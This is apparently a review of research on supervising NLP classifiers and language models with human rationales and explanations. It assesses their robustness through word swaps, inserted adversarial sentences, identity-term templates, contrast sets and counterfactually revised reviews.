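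They tested behaviour on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the group words and that they assumed to be free of hate speech. The stronger penalty raised accuracy from 77.8 per cent to 90.1 per cent, averaged over ten runs. Removing the group words from all texts achieved 89.8 per cent, but F1 on Gab fell from 67.9 to 63.4, compared with 66.7 for the penalty.

This test changes no words, so a classifier that had become less likely to label any post hateful would also do well on it. The Gab results count against that explanation. The penalised model found 69.4 per cent of the hateful posts, compared with 66.8 per cent for the ordinary model. Of the posts the penalised model labelled hateful, 64.3 per cent were hateful, compared with 69.9 per cent for the ordinary model.

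Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), several of whom had worked on the previous study, ran the missing template test in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They used RoBERTa and measured a group word's importance by how much the prediction changed when the word was removed. On about 77,000 template sentences, the penalty cut the false-positive gap from 20.0 to 4.2 for models trained on Gab and from 11.5 to 3.8 for models trained on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. However, F1 on ordinary Gab posts fell from 49.6 to 43.4.

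Jin and colleagues also trained RoBERTa with the penalty on half of the Gab posts, then replaced its final classification layer and continued training on the other half without the penalty. The gap was 10.0, compared with 17.7 when neither stage used the penalty. Because the final layer was new, the penalty must have had a lasting effect on the layers below it.

The same approach failed for dialect. Classifiers wrongly flag many harmless tweets in African American English, so Jin and colleagues penalised reliance on the words its speakers use most often. On a large collection of tweets in the dialect, all assumed to be harmless, accuracy fell from 78.8 to 76.6 per cent. A dialect also shows in spelling, grammar and many less common words, so a classifier can probably still recognise it when it relies less on a short list of words.

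### A flat slope and a whole-word change

The explanation methods used by Liu and Avci and by Kennedy and colleagues both account for changes as large as a whole word. Penalizing the ordinary gradient gives much weaker protection, because the model's output can be flat around the values that occur in the data and still change between them. Dimanov and colleagues suggested this kind of flatness for sensitive features.

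Suppose an experimenter moves from the vector for "movie" (t = 0) to the vector for "film" (t = 1), and the probability of "negative" for the example review changes as

p(t) = 0.90 − 0.25(3t² − 2t³).

Between the original review (t = 0) and the edited one (t = 1), the slope of the probability is −1.5t(1 − t), which is zero at both ends. A gradient explainer would therefore give this direction no importance in either version, even though the swap lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.65.

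In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found such curves in practice. They trained a small network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter, and penalised the gradient in the vertical direction. The boundary between the classes ran vertically at every training point, as intended, but curved between those points. A strong penalty on the size of the network's weights made the whole function smoother, which straightened the boundary.

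They also prove a result for Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. Even if the slope in the irrelevant direction is zero at every training point, the change in output after a step of size δ has a lower bound that grows with δ. The bound is small only if the function is very smooth overall. The proof does not cover neural networks, so the evidence for networks comes from experiments.

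Smoothness also weakens a model's response to features that matter. Heo and colleagues placed each handwritten digit beside a coloured patch that indicated the correct label in training and a wrong one in testing. An ordinary network got 15.1 per cent of the test digits right, and a gradient penalty on the patch raised this to 72.5 per cent. But the penalty flattened the network's response to both the patch and the digit. The typical gradient on the patch was only 0.0023, yet this was still 26 per cent of the gradient on the digit.

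Their alternative is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the right label each time. One version computes bounds on the output for all changes up to a given size. It reached 68.1 per cent on the digits. Its gradient on the patch was larger (6.7), but only 5 per cent of its gradient on the digit. Combined with the gradient penalty, it reached 96.9 per cent.

Training on changed inputs becomes harder when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with D irrelevant features that each copy the target exactly and one relevant feature that is slightly noisy. When training adds random noise to the irrelevant features, the relevant one receives the weight

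K / (K + D),

where K is larger the less noisy the relevant feature is. With K = 10, the weight is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features and 0.1 for 90. A film review has hundreds of unmarked words. Few of them predict the label nearly so well, but a classifier can combine many weak cues.

Heo and colleagues worked with images, where a feature can change gradually. The nearest equivalent in text is to train on copies of each review with unmarked words swapped. Like Dembinsky and colleagues' masked backgrounds, this works most directly when the developer can separate the shortcut from the real evidence.

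### Inserted sentences that mislead

An experimenter can also test invariance by adding text outside the rationale. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) does this with two-stage models, in which a selector reads the whole input and chooses some of its sentences or words, and a predictor then sees only those. The displayed explanation is therefore the predictor's entire input, so a change to it can't be purely cosmetic, as it can with attention, though the selector may still choose the wrong text.

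Their strongest attack inserts a sentence that resembles the question or claim but does not change the correct answer. In FEVER, one of the tasks, the model judges whether a passage supports a claim. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the passage. They put the sentence at the beginning or the end and averaged the results. The table compares a selector trained only on the task with one also trained on human rationales. MultiRC and SQuAD are question-answering tasks. Scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other tasks. For SQuAD, the sentence containing the answer serves as the rationale.

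| Task and supervision | Match with rationales | Score, original | Score, attacked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, none | 36.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 5.2 |
| FEVER, human | 50.6 | 90.2 | 81.4 | 8.8 |
| MultiRC, none | 15.8 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 1.8 |
| MultiRC, human | 36.1 | 68.7 | 63.7 | 5.0 |
| SQuAD, none | 86.2 | 77.1 | 56.5 | 20.6 |
| SQuAD, human | 99.5 | 86.5 | 56.5 | 30.0 |

Supervision improved the match with human rationales on every task, but the supervised models' scores fell more under attack. The larger drop doesn't show that supervision made them worse, because they started from higher scores on clean text. With the attack sentence inserted, the supervised and unsupervised models were level on SQuAD and MultiRC and about a point apart on FEVER, so the attack cancelled the benefit of supervision.

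Chen and colleagues trace the larger falls to what the selectors picked. The next table covers FEVER with the inserted sentence at the beginning.

| Selected sentences | Unsupervised: share | Unsupervised: accuracy | Supervised: share | Supervised: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and inserted sentence | 34% | 83.3 | 77% | 85.5 |
| Evidence only | 32% | 91.1 | 11% | 92.4 |
| Inserted sentence only | 22% | 73.6 | 12% | 74.1 |
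| Neither | 12% | 77.7 | under 1% | 68.0 |

The supervised selector found the real evidence in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 66 per cent for the unsupervised selector. But it also picked the inserted sentence in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent. The inserted sentence was designed to resemble the claim, and because human rationales in FEVER are sentences that bear on the claim, the supervised selector may have learned to pick any sentence that resembles it.

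This explains only part of the difference between the two falls in accuracy. When the attack sentence came at the beginning of the passage, accuracy fell by 5.3 points with supervision and 4.8 without it. These falls were close because finding the evidence more often made up for much of the harm. Most of the difference in the averages must therefore come from attacks at the end of the passage, for which Chen and colleagues do not give the same breakdown.

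The two-stage design is unusual, but the tests also covered BERT models that read the whole input and mark the rationale through a second output. Without rationale supervision, these models' scores fell by 12.8 points on FEVER, 7.7 on MultiRC and 28.1 on SQuAD. With it, they fell by 14.8, 7.5 and 29.7. Learning to mark the evidence did not meaningfully protect the models against text outside it.

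As a remedy, Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the selector to leave them out. With this training, the supervised model's fall on FEVER shrank from 8.8 to 3.9 points, and the share of cases in which it selected only the evidence rose from 11 to 64 per cent. The unsupervised model's fall shrank from 5.2 to 0.6 points. On MultiRC, the supervised model hardly benefited and still fell by 4.6 points.

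The results depend heavily on the strength of the inserted text. Random words or Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only one or two points, so a test with those edits would have shown all the models to be nearly invariant. But when "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" was inserted into hotel reviews judged for cleanliness, the unsupervised selector picked the adjective 98.5 per cent of the time. It had learned to select words about cleanliness whether or not they described the hotel.

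### When the explanation moves and the prediction does not

Inserting text can also change which words a two-stage model selects while preserving its prediction. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) used the model's gradients to search for strings of words with this effect, and inserted five of them, each five tokens long, into every text. In one beer review, adding words such as "yet coincidentally first as given" left the prediction correct but made the model select words that were meaningless to a reader.

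In attacks on five kinds of model across five datasets, supervision with human rationales did not prevent models from dropping words that people had marked and selecting inserted words instead.

A low invariance error therefore does not prove that a model uses the same evidence before and after an edit. The predictor in these models receives only the selected words, so when an edit changes the selection but not the prediction, the prediction must come from partly different words. One possible reason is a known training fault in which the predictor learns to infer the label from uninformative tokens such as commas. The experiment does not show how often ordinary edits have this effect, because the inserted strings are nothing like natural text and an attacker needs access to the model's internals to search for them.

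Stable explanations are also weak evidence of what a model relies on. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an image classifier's explanations can agree before and after a picture is flipped even if its decisions rest on different evidence. They trained classifiers to use corresponding regions in both versions, with explanations that measured how image regions affected the output. This nearly doubled the stability of the explanations in one set of models, from 0.14 to 0.27. In another set, accuracy on transformed images rose by about half a point.

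### Identity swaps in recent work

Recent studies of identity swaps mostly concern models without rationale supervision, but they show how to run the test well. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) filled each of 421 templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech classifiers, with the names of seven groups in turn. For every template, they compared the error for one group with the average error for the other six, so differences in wording between templates could not affect the result.

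All four large language models tested had a balanced accuracy above 95 per cent. Yet changing only the group mentioned changed the verdict on 0.9 to 10.5 per cent of the hateful templates, depending on the model. The least consistent model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups.

Differences between groups in false positives mostly disappeared once every group appeared in the same sentences. They had come largely from reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. A gap measured on ordinary posts may reflect such differences in the posts as well as the model's reliance on the group's name.

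The closest recent evidence on models supervised with rationales comes from Talukdar and colleagues, who measured how well explanations matched human rationales for posts about eight groups. For integrated gradients, rationale supervision alone reduced the largest difference in this match between groups from 0.058 to 0.052. This measure cannot show whether a prediction would change if the post named another group.

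A swap test would be particularly useful for such models because annotators may mark a group's name as part of the reason a post is hateful. The model could then rely more on the name, as it could on a planted cue inside the rationale, and wrongly label harmless posts that mention the group as hateful.

### Passing the test without using the rationale

A developer who knows the edits can train on them. If every training review appears with both "movie" and "film" under the same label, the classifier will probably stop distinguishing the two words. This changes what the classifier relies on, but the change comes from the extra copies rather than the rationales, and it may not extend to "flick". In an extreme case, Liu and Avci's network replaces all identity words with one symbol, so swapping them produces no gap, but it had the worst F1 on real comments. Testing on words and sentence patterns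 absent from training would show how far the change extends.

Training on swaps does not guarantee success even on similar templates. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), models trained on comments with swapped identity words treated groups more equally than the original model did in harmless phrases such as "hug [identity]". In toxic phrases such as "destroy [identity]", they treated groups less equally in every category except age. Testing only harmless phrases would have made the training look successful.

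A model can also learn to recognise edited text, as Hsia and colleagues' case detector did with deletions. Templates are short and formulaic, and automatic replacement may produce unnatural phrases. A model that gave all such texts the same cautious answer would have almost no invariance error. Chen and colleagues' remedy could work partly this way, by teaching the selector to reject sentences that seem out of place. Edits are much harder to detect when both versions are natural, as with "movie" and "film".

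A model can most easily lower its invariance error by becoming less sensitive to everything. If we halve the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of each prediction by the unsupervised model in the invented example, the three probabilities change from 0.90, 0.60 and 0.65 to 0.75, 0.55 and 0.58. The invariance error drops from 0.25 to 0.17, although every text keeps its predicted label. Sensitivity also drops, from 0.30 to 0.20, which shows that the lower error comes from a general loss of sensitivity.

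Training can produce this effect even when no one intends to deceive, as the gradient penalty did in Heo and colleagues' digit experiment. Researchers who report only the invariance error could mistake the effect for success. They can guard against this by measuring sensitivity on the same texts, or by counting how many predicted labels change, since rescaling the probabilities cannot alter that count.

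## Contrast sets and human-revised texts

Contrast sets test whether a classifier changes its answer when people edit a test example just enough to change its correct label. An edit that doesn't affect the label, such as replacing "movie" with "film", should not change the answer.

### Making a contrast set

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had researchers edit test examples from ten datasets by hand. In most cases, the editors had built the dataset themselves. They changed as little as they could and did not see any model's answers, so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes. In one negative film review, "The premise is promising, gags are copious" became "The premise is perfect, gags are hilarious", and a few more changes made the whole review positive.

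An original and its edited versions form a group. Contrast consistency is the share of groups in which the model classifies every text correctly. Suppose a model classifies 100 reviews, each with one edited version, and gets 90 originals and 80 edited versions right. Its accuracy across all 200 texts is 85 per cent. But if the 10 errors on originals and the 20 errors on edited versions fall in different groups, only 70 groups are fully correct, so consistency is 70 per cent.

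With two labels and edits that always reverse the label, a model that gets exactly one version right must have given both versions the same label. A fully correct pair counts in both accuracies and a half-correct pair in only one, so

share of pairs given one label = accuracy on originals + accuracy on edited versions − 2 × consistency.

In the example, the edit failed to change the model's answer in 90 + 80 − 140 = 30 per cent of pairs.

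Gardner and colleagues tested BERT on 488 pairs of film reviews. It scored 93.8 per cent on originals and 84.2 on edited versions, and labelled both correctly in 77.8 per cent of pairs, a measure called consistency. These scores imply that in nearly all the remaining pairs, about 22 per cent of the total, it gave both versions the same label. People did about equally well on both, scoring 94.3 per cent on originals and 93.9 on edited versions.

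The gap was larger for a program that analyses grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The program attached 64.7 per cent of such phrases correctly in the originals, but its consistency was only 17.3 per cent. It mostly based its choice on the words before the phrase rather than on the phrase's content.

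### Reviews revised by crowd workers

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected similar pairs on a larger scale, mainly for training. They asked crowd workers to revise about 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers inserted words such as "predictable", put praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10".

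There is usually more than one way to reverse the sentiment of a review. When two workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by 25.5 per cent on average, and by 16.2 per cent in the longest reviews. A revised text therefore shows one set of changes that is enough to reverse the sentiment, and it may leave other opinion words untouched.

The table gives accuracy on original and revised test reviews. The support vector machine (SVM) is a simple classifier that gives each word a fixed weight.

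| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones. It had learned to treat "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive. Workers had no reason to change those words when revising the reviews, so the words now predicted the wrong label. BERT lost only five points of accuracy, perhaps because pretraining had made it less dependent on such patterns.

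### What a pair can show

Suppose a classifier computes the log-odds of "negative" by adding a contribution from each word: 2 for "hate", −2 for "love", 1.5 for "movie" and −1.5 for "film".

| Text | Log-odds of "negative" | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| I hate this movie | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| I love this movie | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| I hate this film | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| I love this film | −3.5 | 0.03 |

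The first two rows form a contrast pair. The classifier gets both right, so it must respond to the change from "hate" to "love". But both texts contain "movie", so the pair cannot show how much that word contributes. The third row replaces "movie" with "film" in the first review, which lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.97 to 0.62. The shortcut therefore still has a large effect on a classifier with perfect consistency.

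The pair does limit how strong the shortcut can be. If "movie" contributed 2.5 instead of 1.5, "I love this movie" would have log-odds of 0.5, and the classifier would wrongly call it negative. Passing the pair means the edited words outweigh everything the two versions share, but the shared words may still affect the prediction. To measure their influence, an experimenter also has to keep the rationale and change the shortcut, as the token swaps do.

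Consistency depends only on the predicted labels, not on the explanation the model displays. If an explanation loss raises consistency, it has changed the classifier itself.

Consistency may still improve for reasons unrelated to the rationale. A classifier with a constant bias of 2.5 towards "negative" fails the same pair as one that relies too heavily on "movie". Training that removes this bias will raise consistency even if the model gives "hate" and "love" no more weight than before. General regularisation could have this effect, so contrast-set tests need a control with random rationales, just as accuracy tests do.

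### ER-Test

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) made the fullest use of contrast sets on models with rationale supervision, in *ER-Test*. They trained BigBird with three seeds per condition and supervised one of three explainers: input times gradient, last-layer attention, or the extractor network from UNIREX, trained here without the losses that target the erasure scores. They tried six explanation losses with each explainer: squared error, absolute error, Huber loss (a mixture of those two), binary cross-entropy, Kullback–Leibler divergence and order loss.

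They tested the models in three ways:

- **Unseen datasets.** Sentiment models trained on SST snippets classified Amazon, Yelp and full-length film reviews. Inference models trained on e-SNLI classified pairs from MNLI.
- **Contrast sets.** The sentiment models classified Gardner and colleagues' film-review pairs. The inference models classified groups from LIT, a method that generates contrast sets automatically.
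- **Functional tests.** Short texts written from templates each tested one ability, such as recognising opinion words, coping with typing errors or handling negation.

The table gives sentiment results for some of the 18 combinations. The last column applies the formula above to their averages.

| Supervised explainer and loss | SST | Yelp | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited | Consistency | Same label for both versions |
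|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 92.1 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 73.9 | 25.7 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 89.4 | 81.3 | 18.3 |
| Input times gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 94.6 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 81.5 | 18.0 |
| Input times gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 69.7 | 29.9 |
| UNIREX extractor, absolute error | 94.7 | 92.1 | 90.0 | 85.9 | 76.3 | 23.2 |

For sentiment, gains on unseen datasets carried over to the contrast set. The better-performing supervised models changed their predictions to match the edit in more pairs, and the combination that did badly on Yelp also did badly here. All six attention losses gave a consistency between 78.5 and 81.8.

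This is the most favourable behavioural result for ordinary rationale supervision, but it is fragile. Consistency without supervision had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three seeds. The 7.4-point gain from supervising attention with an absolute-error loss is therefore about 2.7 standard errors, which is borderline with so few runs. The agreement among the six losses is weaker evidence than it seems, because Joshi and colleagues compared them all with the same three unsupervised runs.

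Another of their experiments shows how unstable the measure is. They started with 1,000 labelled reviews and no rationales, which gave a consistency of 71.8. Adding four labelled reviews lowered it to 68.2, and adding rationales for five of the existing reviews raised it to 73.8. It is very unlikely that so few examples caused these changes. After annotators had worked for an estimated 48 hours, consistency was 77.1 if they had labelled new reviews and 73.4 if they had marked rationales.

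The sentiment models were also not trained on full-length reviews, so their consistency reflects how well they handled a new kind of text as well as how they responded to edits. The contrast-set gain could come mostly from fewer bad runs, as did the out-of-domain gains that Ferreira and colleagues found with much the same network and data. Training models on random rationales could have resolved this, but Joshi and colleagues did not do so.

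They also tried a less laborious kind of rationale, marking every word that appeared in a dictionary of sentiment words. Consistency reached 83.5, higher than with rationales marked text by text. That is plausible, since editors reverse the sentiment of reviews largely by swapping such words. But the figures need checking, because the table gives accuracies of 91.1 and 91.9 per cent and a consistency of 79.6 for attention with Huber loss. With those accuracies, at most 17 per cent of pairs can contain an error, so consistency cannot be below 83.

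The gains did not carry over to natural language inference. Supervising input times gradient with order loss raised F1 on MNLI from 46.2 to 55.3 and accuracy on LIT's edited examples from 43.7 to 52.8 per cent. But consistency, the share of groups in which the model answered every example correctly, went from 16.8 to 16.2. Across gradient and attention supervision, consistency ranged from 14.9 to 19.3, compared with a baseline of 16.8 with a standard deviation of 3.2. The inference models were weak even without supervision, so the result is limited evidence about better ones.

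The functional tests ranked the methods differently again. Supervising input times gradient generally lowered failure rates, supervising attention had mixed results, and supervising the UNIREX extractor raised failure rates. Order loss on input times gradient did best, but it had the lowest consistency of any gradient-supervised model on film reviews. A developer who reported only one of the three kinds of test could have recommended or rejected this combination, depending on which test they reported.

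### Supervised attention on harder inference tests

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used a much larger training set, the 550,152 sentence pairs of SNLI. Each pair has a premise, such as "Wet brown dog swims towards camera", and a hypothesis, such as "A dog is sleeping in his bed", which here contradicts it. Annotators had marked the important words and explained the label in a sentence. Stacey and colleagues turned both into targets for BERT's last-layer attention and got the best results by supervising three of that layer's twelve heads.

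Models often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a model gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis. Models that rely on shallow word matching score poorly on HANS, and people wrote the pairs in ANLI to mislead models. The table gives average accuracy over 25 seeds and the share of the unsupervised model's errors that supervision removed.

| Test set | Unsupervised | Supervised | Errors removed |
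|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 3.9% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 3.8% |
| MNLI | 72.40 | 73.28 | 3.2% |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | 3.7% |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.6% |

With 25 seeds, the gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI are small but well established. The gain on HANS is less certain because it is not significant after correcting for tests on seven datasets. Stacey and colleagues emphasise that the gain on SNLI-hard was twice the gain on SNLI as a whole, but the error rate on SNLI-hard was also twice as high. Supervision removed a similar share of errors on four of the five test sets, as a small general improvement would, so the results do not show that reliance on the hypothesis in particular changed.

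Their control is more informative. They shuffled the target attention among the words of each sentence, which trained the model to attend to the wrong words. Accuracy fell below that of the unsupervised model, to 89.50 per cent on SNLI and 78.84 on SNLI-hard. General regularisation therefore does not explain the gains, unlike in many of Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments. This difference may be due to the size of the training set, since a model trained on half a million examples needs less regularisation.

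Stacey and colleagues also found that the share of attention on the premise rose from 31.1 to 54.8 per cent in the layer below the supervised one, so the change was not confined to the layer that the loss trained. They suggest that closer attention to the premise explains the better results on SNLI-hard, but the control makes this doubtful. Shuffling the target within each sentence preserves the total attention it assigns to the premise, so the shuffled models probably attended to the premise more as well, yet they got worse. Which words received the attention seems to have mattered more than how much the premise received in total.

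None of this measures reliance directly. Kaushik and colleagues had already published SNLI pairs with revised premises, which would have been a natural test. A model given only the hypothesis scored 69.0 per cent on ordinary SNLI but 15.4 per cent on the revised pairs, well below the 34.6 per cent from always giving the most common label.

### Adding noise to rationales or to everything else

Two years before *ER-Test*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, asked why a model would use irrelevant words. They began with a linear regression in which a feature x₁ determines the outcome and x₂ does not, though the two are correlated because they share a cause. If x₁ is measured exactly, the regression gives x₂ a weight of zero. If x₁ is noisy, x₂ helps make up for the information lost to noise. With every coefficient and variance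 in their formulas set to 1, the weights are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. As the noise on x₁ grows without limit, the weights approach 0 and 0.5.

If rationale words are like x₁, adding noise to them should make a classifier rely more on the other words and reduce its accuracy most on data from new sources. Adding noise to the other words should make it rely more on the rationale. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing words in the training texts with random ones. The rationale was the words crowd workers had edited in the shorter film reviews, and the words annotators had highlighted in the full-length reviews. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when all the words of one kind were replaced.

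| Model and training reviews | Same source, rationale replaced | Same source, other words replaced | Yelp, rationale replaced | Yelp, other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, shorter | −11 | −10 | −28.7 | +1.5 |
| BERT, shorter | −18.4 | −16.1 | −31.4 | −13.6 |
| SVM, full-length | −11 | −17.3 | −16.9 | −14.6 |
| Longformer, full-length | −14 | −17.3 | −26.4 | +3.9 |

When trained without rationale words, the first SVM still scored about 77 per cent on film reviews, but only about chance (51 per cent) on Yelp. Unmarked words therefore contain plenty of information that is useful for prediction only within the original collection.

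The results supported the other half of the prediction less well. Replacing the unmarked words improved results on Yelp in two cases and lowered them by about 14 points in the other two. Random words also destroy a review's grammar, which could explain BERT's loss but not the SVM's, because the SVM ignores word order. The first SVM's gain of 1.5 points suggests that its use of unmarked words had done little harm on Yelp.

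In natural language inference, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 75.6 to 53.3 per cent when noise replaced the rationales, and to 70.8 per cent when it replaced the other words. This comparison is biased towards the hypothesis, because Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten tokens marked as rationales, and many of those pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones. When they chose the words by attention or gradients instead of human judgement, the predicted pattern did not appear.

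The experiment shows that human rationales carry information that transfers to new data. Because each row compares newly trained models, it does not show which words a particular classifier uses, a limit it shares with deleting words and retraining. None of these classifiers was trained with an explanation loss.

### Passing by training on revised texts

The simplest way to score well on revised reviews is to train on some. BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews classified 88.3 per cent of Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews correctly. Adding 1,700 revised reviews to its training data, with no explanation loss, raised this to 93.9 per cent, and accuracy on original reviews stayed at 93.2 per cent. If a developer combines rationale supervision with revised training texts, the fair comparison is a model trained on the same texts without rationales.

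Some of that gain may come from learning how the editors write. Workers who made reviews positive often inserted "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". An SVM trained on revised reviews classified the sentiment of other revised reviews with 91.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.0 per cent when it was trained and tested on originals. The revised reviews are therefore easier for a program that only weighs words. BERT could also tell revised reviews from original ones 77.3 per cent of the time.

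A model could combine such detection with a shortcut. If a review looks revised, the words its editor left alone suggest the old label, and the opposite label is correct. Classifiers trained without the edited passages guessed the label with up to 60.2 per cent accuracy. If errors in guessing and in detection were independent, this strategy would be right about

0.773 × 0.602 + 0.227 × 0.398 ≈ 0.56

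of the time, so it could add a little to a score but not produce a high one. Gardner and colleagues advise against supplying contrast sets for training, because a model could learn simple rules that work only on them.

Whether training on revised texts helps a model generalize to other datasets depends on the task. It seems to help with sentiment. BERT trained on originals and revisions scored 85.1 per cent on Amazon reviews and 89.4 on Yelp, compared with 80.0 and 85.3 when trained on the same number of texts, all originals. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found no such advantage for inference. RoBERTa did about equally well on MNLI whether they trained it on 8,300 SNLI pairs, most of them revised, or on 8,300 ordinary pairs.

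On a test that added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis, which doesn't change its truth, the model trained with revisions did worse than one trained on only the 1,700 original pairs. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened an existing link between negative words and contradiction. The crowd workers' edits are consistent with this, since "no" was among the words they inserted most often to turn a true hypothesis into a contradiction.

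Minimal edits also add little variety. The revised training set contained only about 70 per cent as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary one. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) argues that if editors change only a few of the relevant features, a model may learn those and neglect the rest. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) similarly found in simulations that models given counterexamples improved on texts like those counterexamples but still failed on texts that contained only the feature they should have used. More varied edits may help. *CORE* (2022) generates them automatically and reports benefits even compared with human-revised film reviews.

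A contrast set is most informative when its editors did not help produce the training data and when their edits reverse labels in ways that training did not cover. For example, a model that has learned to respond to "hate" and "love" should also recognise that a review is negative after an editor changes it to say that the reviewer wanted a refund.

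## Language models trained to write explanations

The classifiers in the earlier sections display a score for each token. A language model can instead explain its answer in sentences, such as "The review is negative because the writer hates the movie". Developers train models to do this using explanations written by people or other models. This training may change what the answers depend on, or it may only teach the model to write convincing explanations.

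### What changes when the explanation is text

Suppose a model writes a label y and then an explanation e for an input x. Training minimises

L = −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x, y).

The first term is the label loss, and the second falls as the model better imitates the explanations in the training data. Neither term uses attention weights or gradients, so there is no supervised explainer. The generated text is the displayed explanation.

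If the model writes the label before the explanation, the explanation cannot affect the label, and training on explanations can change the labels only through the network's shared weights. If the model writes the explanation first, it can use the explanation to choose the label. But it can still use the original input, so it may cite the word "hate" in its explanation while relying on "movie" to choose the label.

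To test such an explanation, an experimenter works out what it implies about an edited input, makes the edit and checks the new answer. If the explanation is that the answer depends only on the word "hate", replacing "movie" with "film" should not change the answer. Some explanations include an explicit prediction, such as "Without the hint, the answer would change to B", which is easy to mark right or wrong.

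### Early tests of the answers

The first studies tested only whether training on explanations improved the answers. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters, to write a label and then an explanation. For natural language inference, they used SNLI pairs with human-written explanations.

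They searched the training data for existing cues rather than planting their own. These cues were words that accompany one label unusually often, such as "sleeping" with contradiction and "outdoors" with entailment. A test pair counted as hard if its cues pointed only to wrong labels. The table shows accuracy after training on 1,000 pairs, averaged over five seeds, and the change when training included explanations. The revised pairs are those of Kaushik and colleagues.

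| Model | Hard pairs, labels only | With explanations | With shuffled explanations | Revised pairs, labels only | With explanations | With shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 56.86 | +1.41 | −4.40 | 57.85 | +1.04 | −5.60 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47.59 | +3.61 | 0.00 | 48.84 | +0.80 | −2.45 |
| BART-large | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| T5-large | 75.45 | −0.42 | −2.62 | 71.08 | +0.62 | −0.23 |

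The gains are small, and the largest (GPT-2's 3.61) has a standard error of 2.16. Shuffled explanations did not produce them, so general regularisation is an unlikely cause. With more training data, up to 100,000 pairs, explanations tended to lower accuracy on the hard pairs, except in BART-large. Results on commonsense questions were mixed, perhaps because that training set contained only 43 such cues, compared with 3,496 in SNLI.

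Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, trained models to write an explanation before the answer, using data with planted cues. They selected 1,000 training examples so that every text with one label had the cue and no text with the other label did. The four cues were above-average length, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and belonging to one of two clusters of similar texts. The test texts followed the original distribution, so the planted link between cue and label was absent but not reversed.

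The table shows results for the largest GPT-3 model, averaged over the cues. The last two columns give the correlation between the cue and the model's answers, which is 1 for a model that always follows the cue.

| Task | Accuracy, no cue planted: labels only → explanations | Accuracy, cue planted: labels only → explanations | Correlation with cue: labels only | Correlation with cue: explanations |
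|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence makes sense | 97.0 → 95.6 | 91.9 → 91.7 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Fact checking | 84.2 → 85.0 | 69.1 → 79.1 | 0.540 | 0.232 |
| Entailment | 91.6 → 89.2 | 71.4 → 84.4 | 0.494 | 0.179 |
| Offensive posts | 79.0 → 75.0 | 68.4 → 70.8 | 0.372 | 0.287 |

(The planted-cue figures for offensive posts are recalculated from the four cues. Ludan and colleagues print 0.161 for the last one, which does not match their own results for each cue.)

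Explanations helped most where the ordinary model followed the cue most closely. But when length predicted offensiveness, accuracy rose only from 50.4 to 53.4 per cent, which is close to guessing.

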